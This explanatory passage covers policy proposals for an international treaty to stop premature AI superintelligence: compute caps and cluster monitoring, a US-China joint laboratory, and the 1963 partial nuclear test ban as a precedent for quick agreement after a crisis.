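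*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would halt dangerous advances while keeping today's useful AI available. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of California's threshold, and require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Sixteen such chips would take about five years to reach the training limit, so inspectors could ignore smaller clusters. The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods, which could otherwise allow dangerous advances with less computing power, but this would require governments to police what scientists study.

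Such a treaty would end the American lead and impose heavy costs on the AI industry, and inspections could leak secrets. Neither government has shown any sign of wanting one. LawAI considers disarmament much harder for AI than for missiles and proposes that the two countries run the world's best AI laboratory together, so that neither gains an advantage. That would avoid some inspections, but each country would still have to check that the other wasn't secretly running a better laboratory.

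A full treaty is probably out of reach for now, as skeptics argue, but a crisis can lead governments to agree quickly if experts have already done the technical work. In July 1963, nine months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated a partial ban on nuclear tests in less than two weeks, after years of earlier talks. They banned the tests they could detect from outside each other's territory and left out underground ones because they could not agree on inspections.
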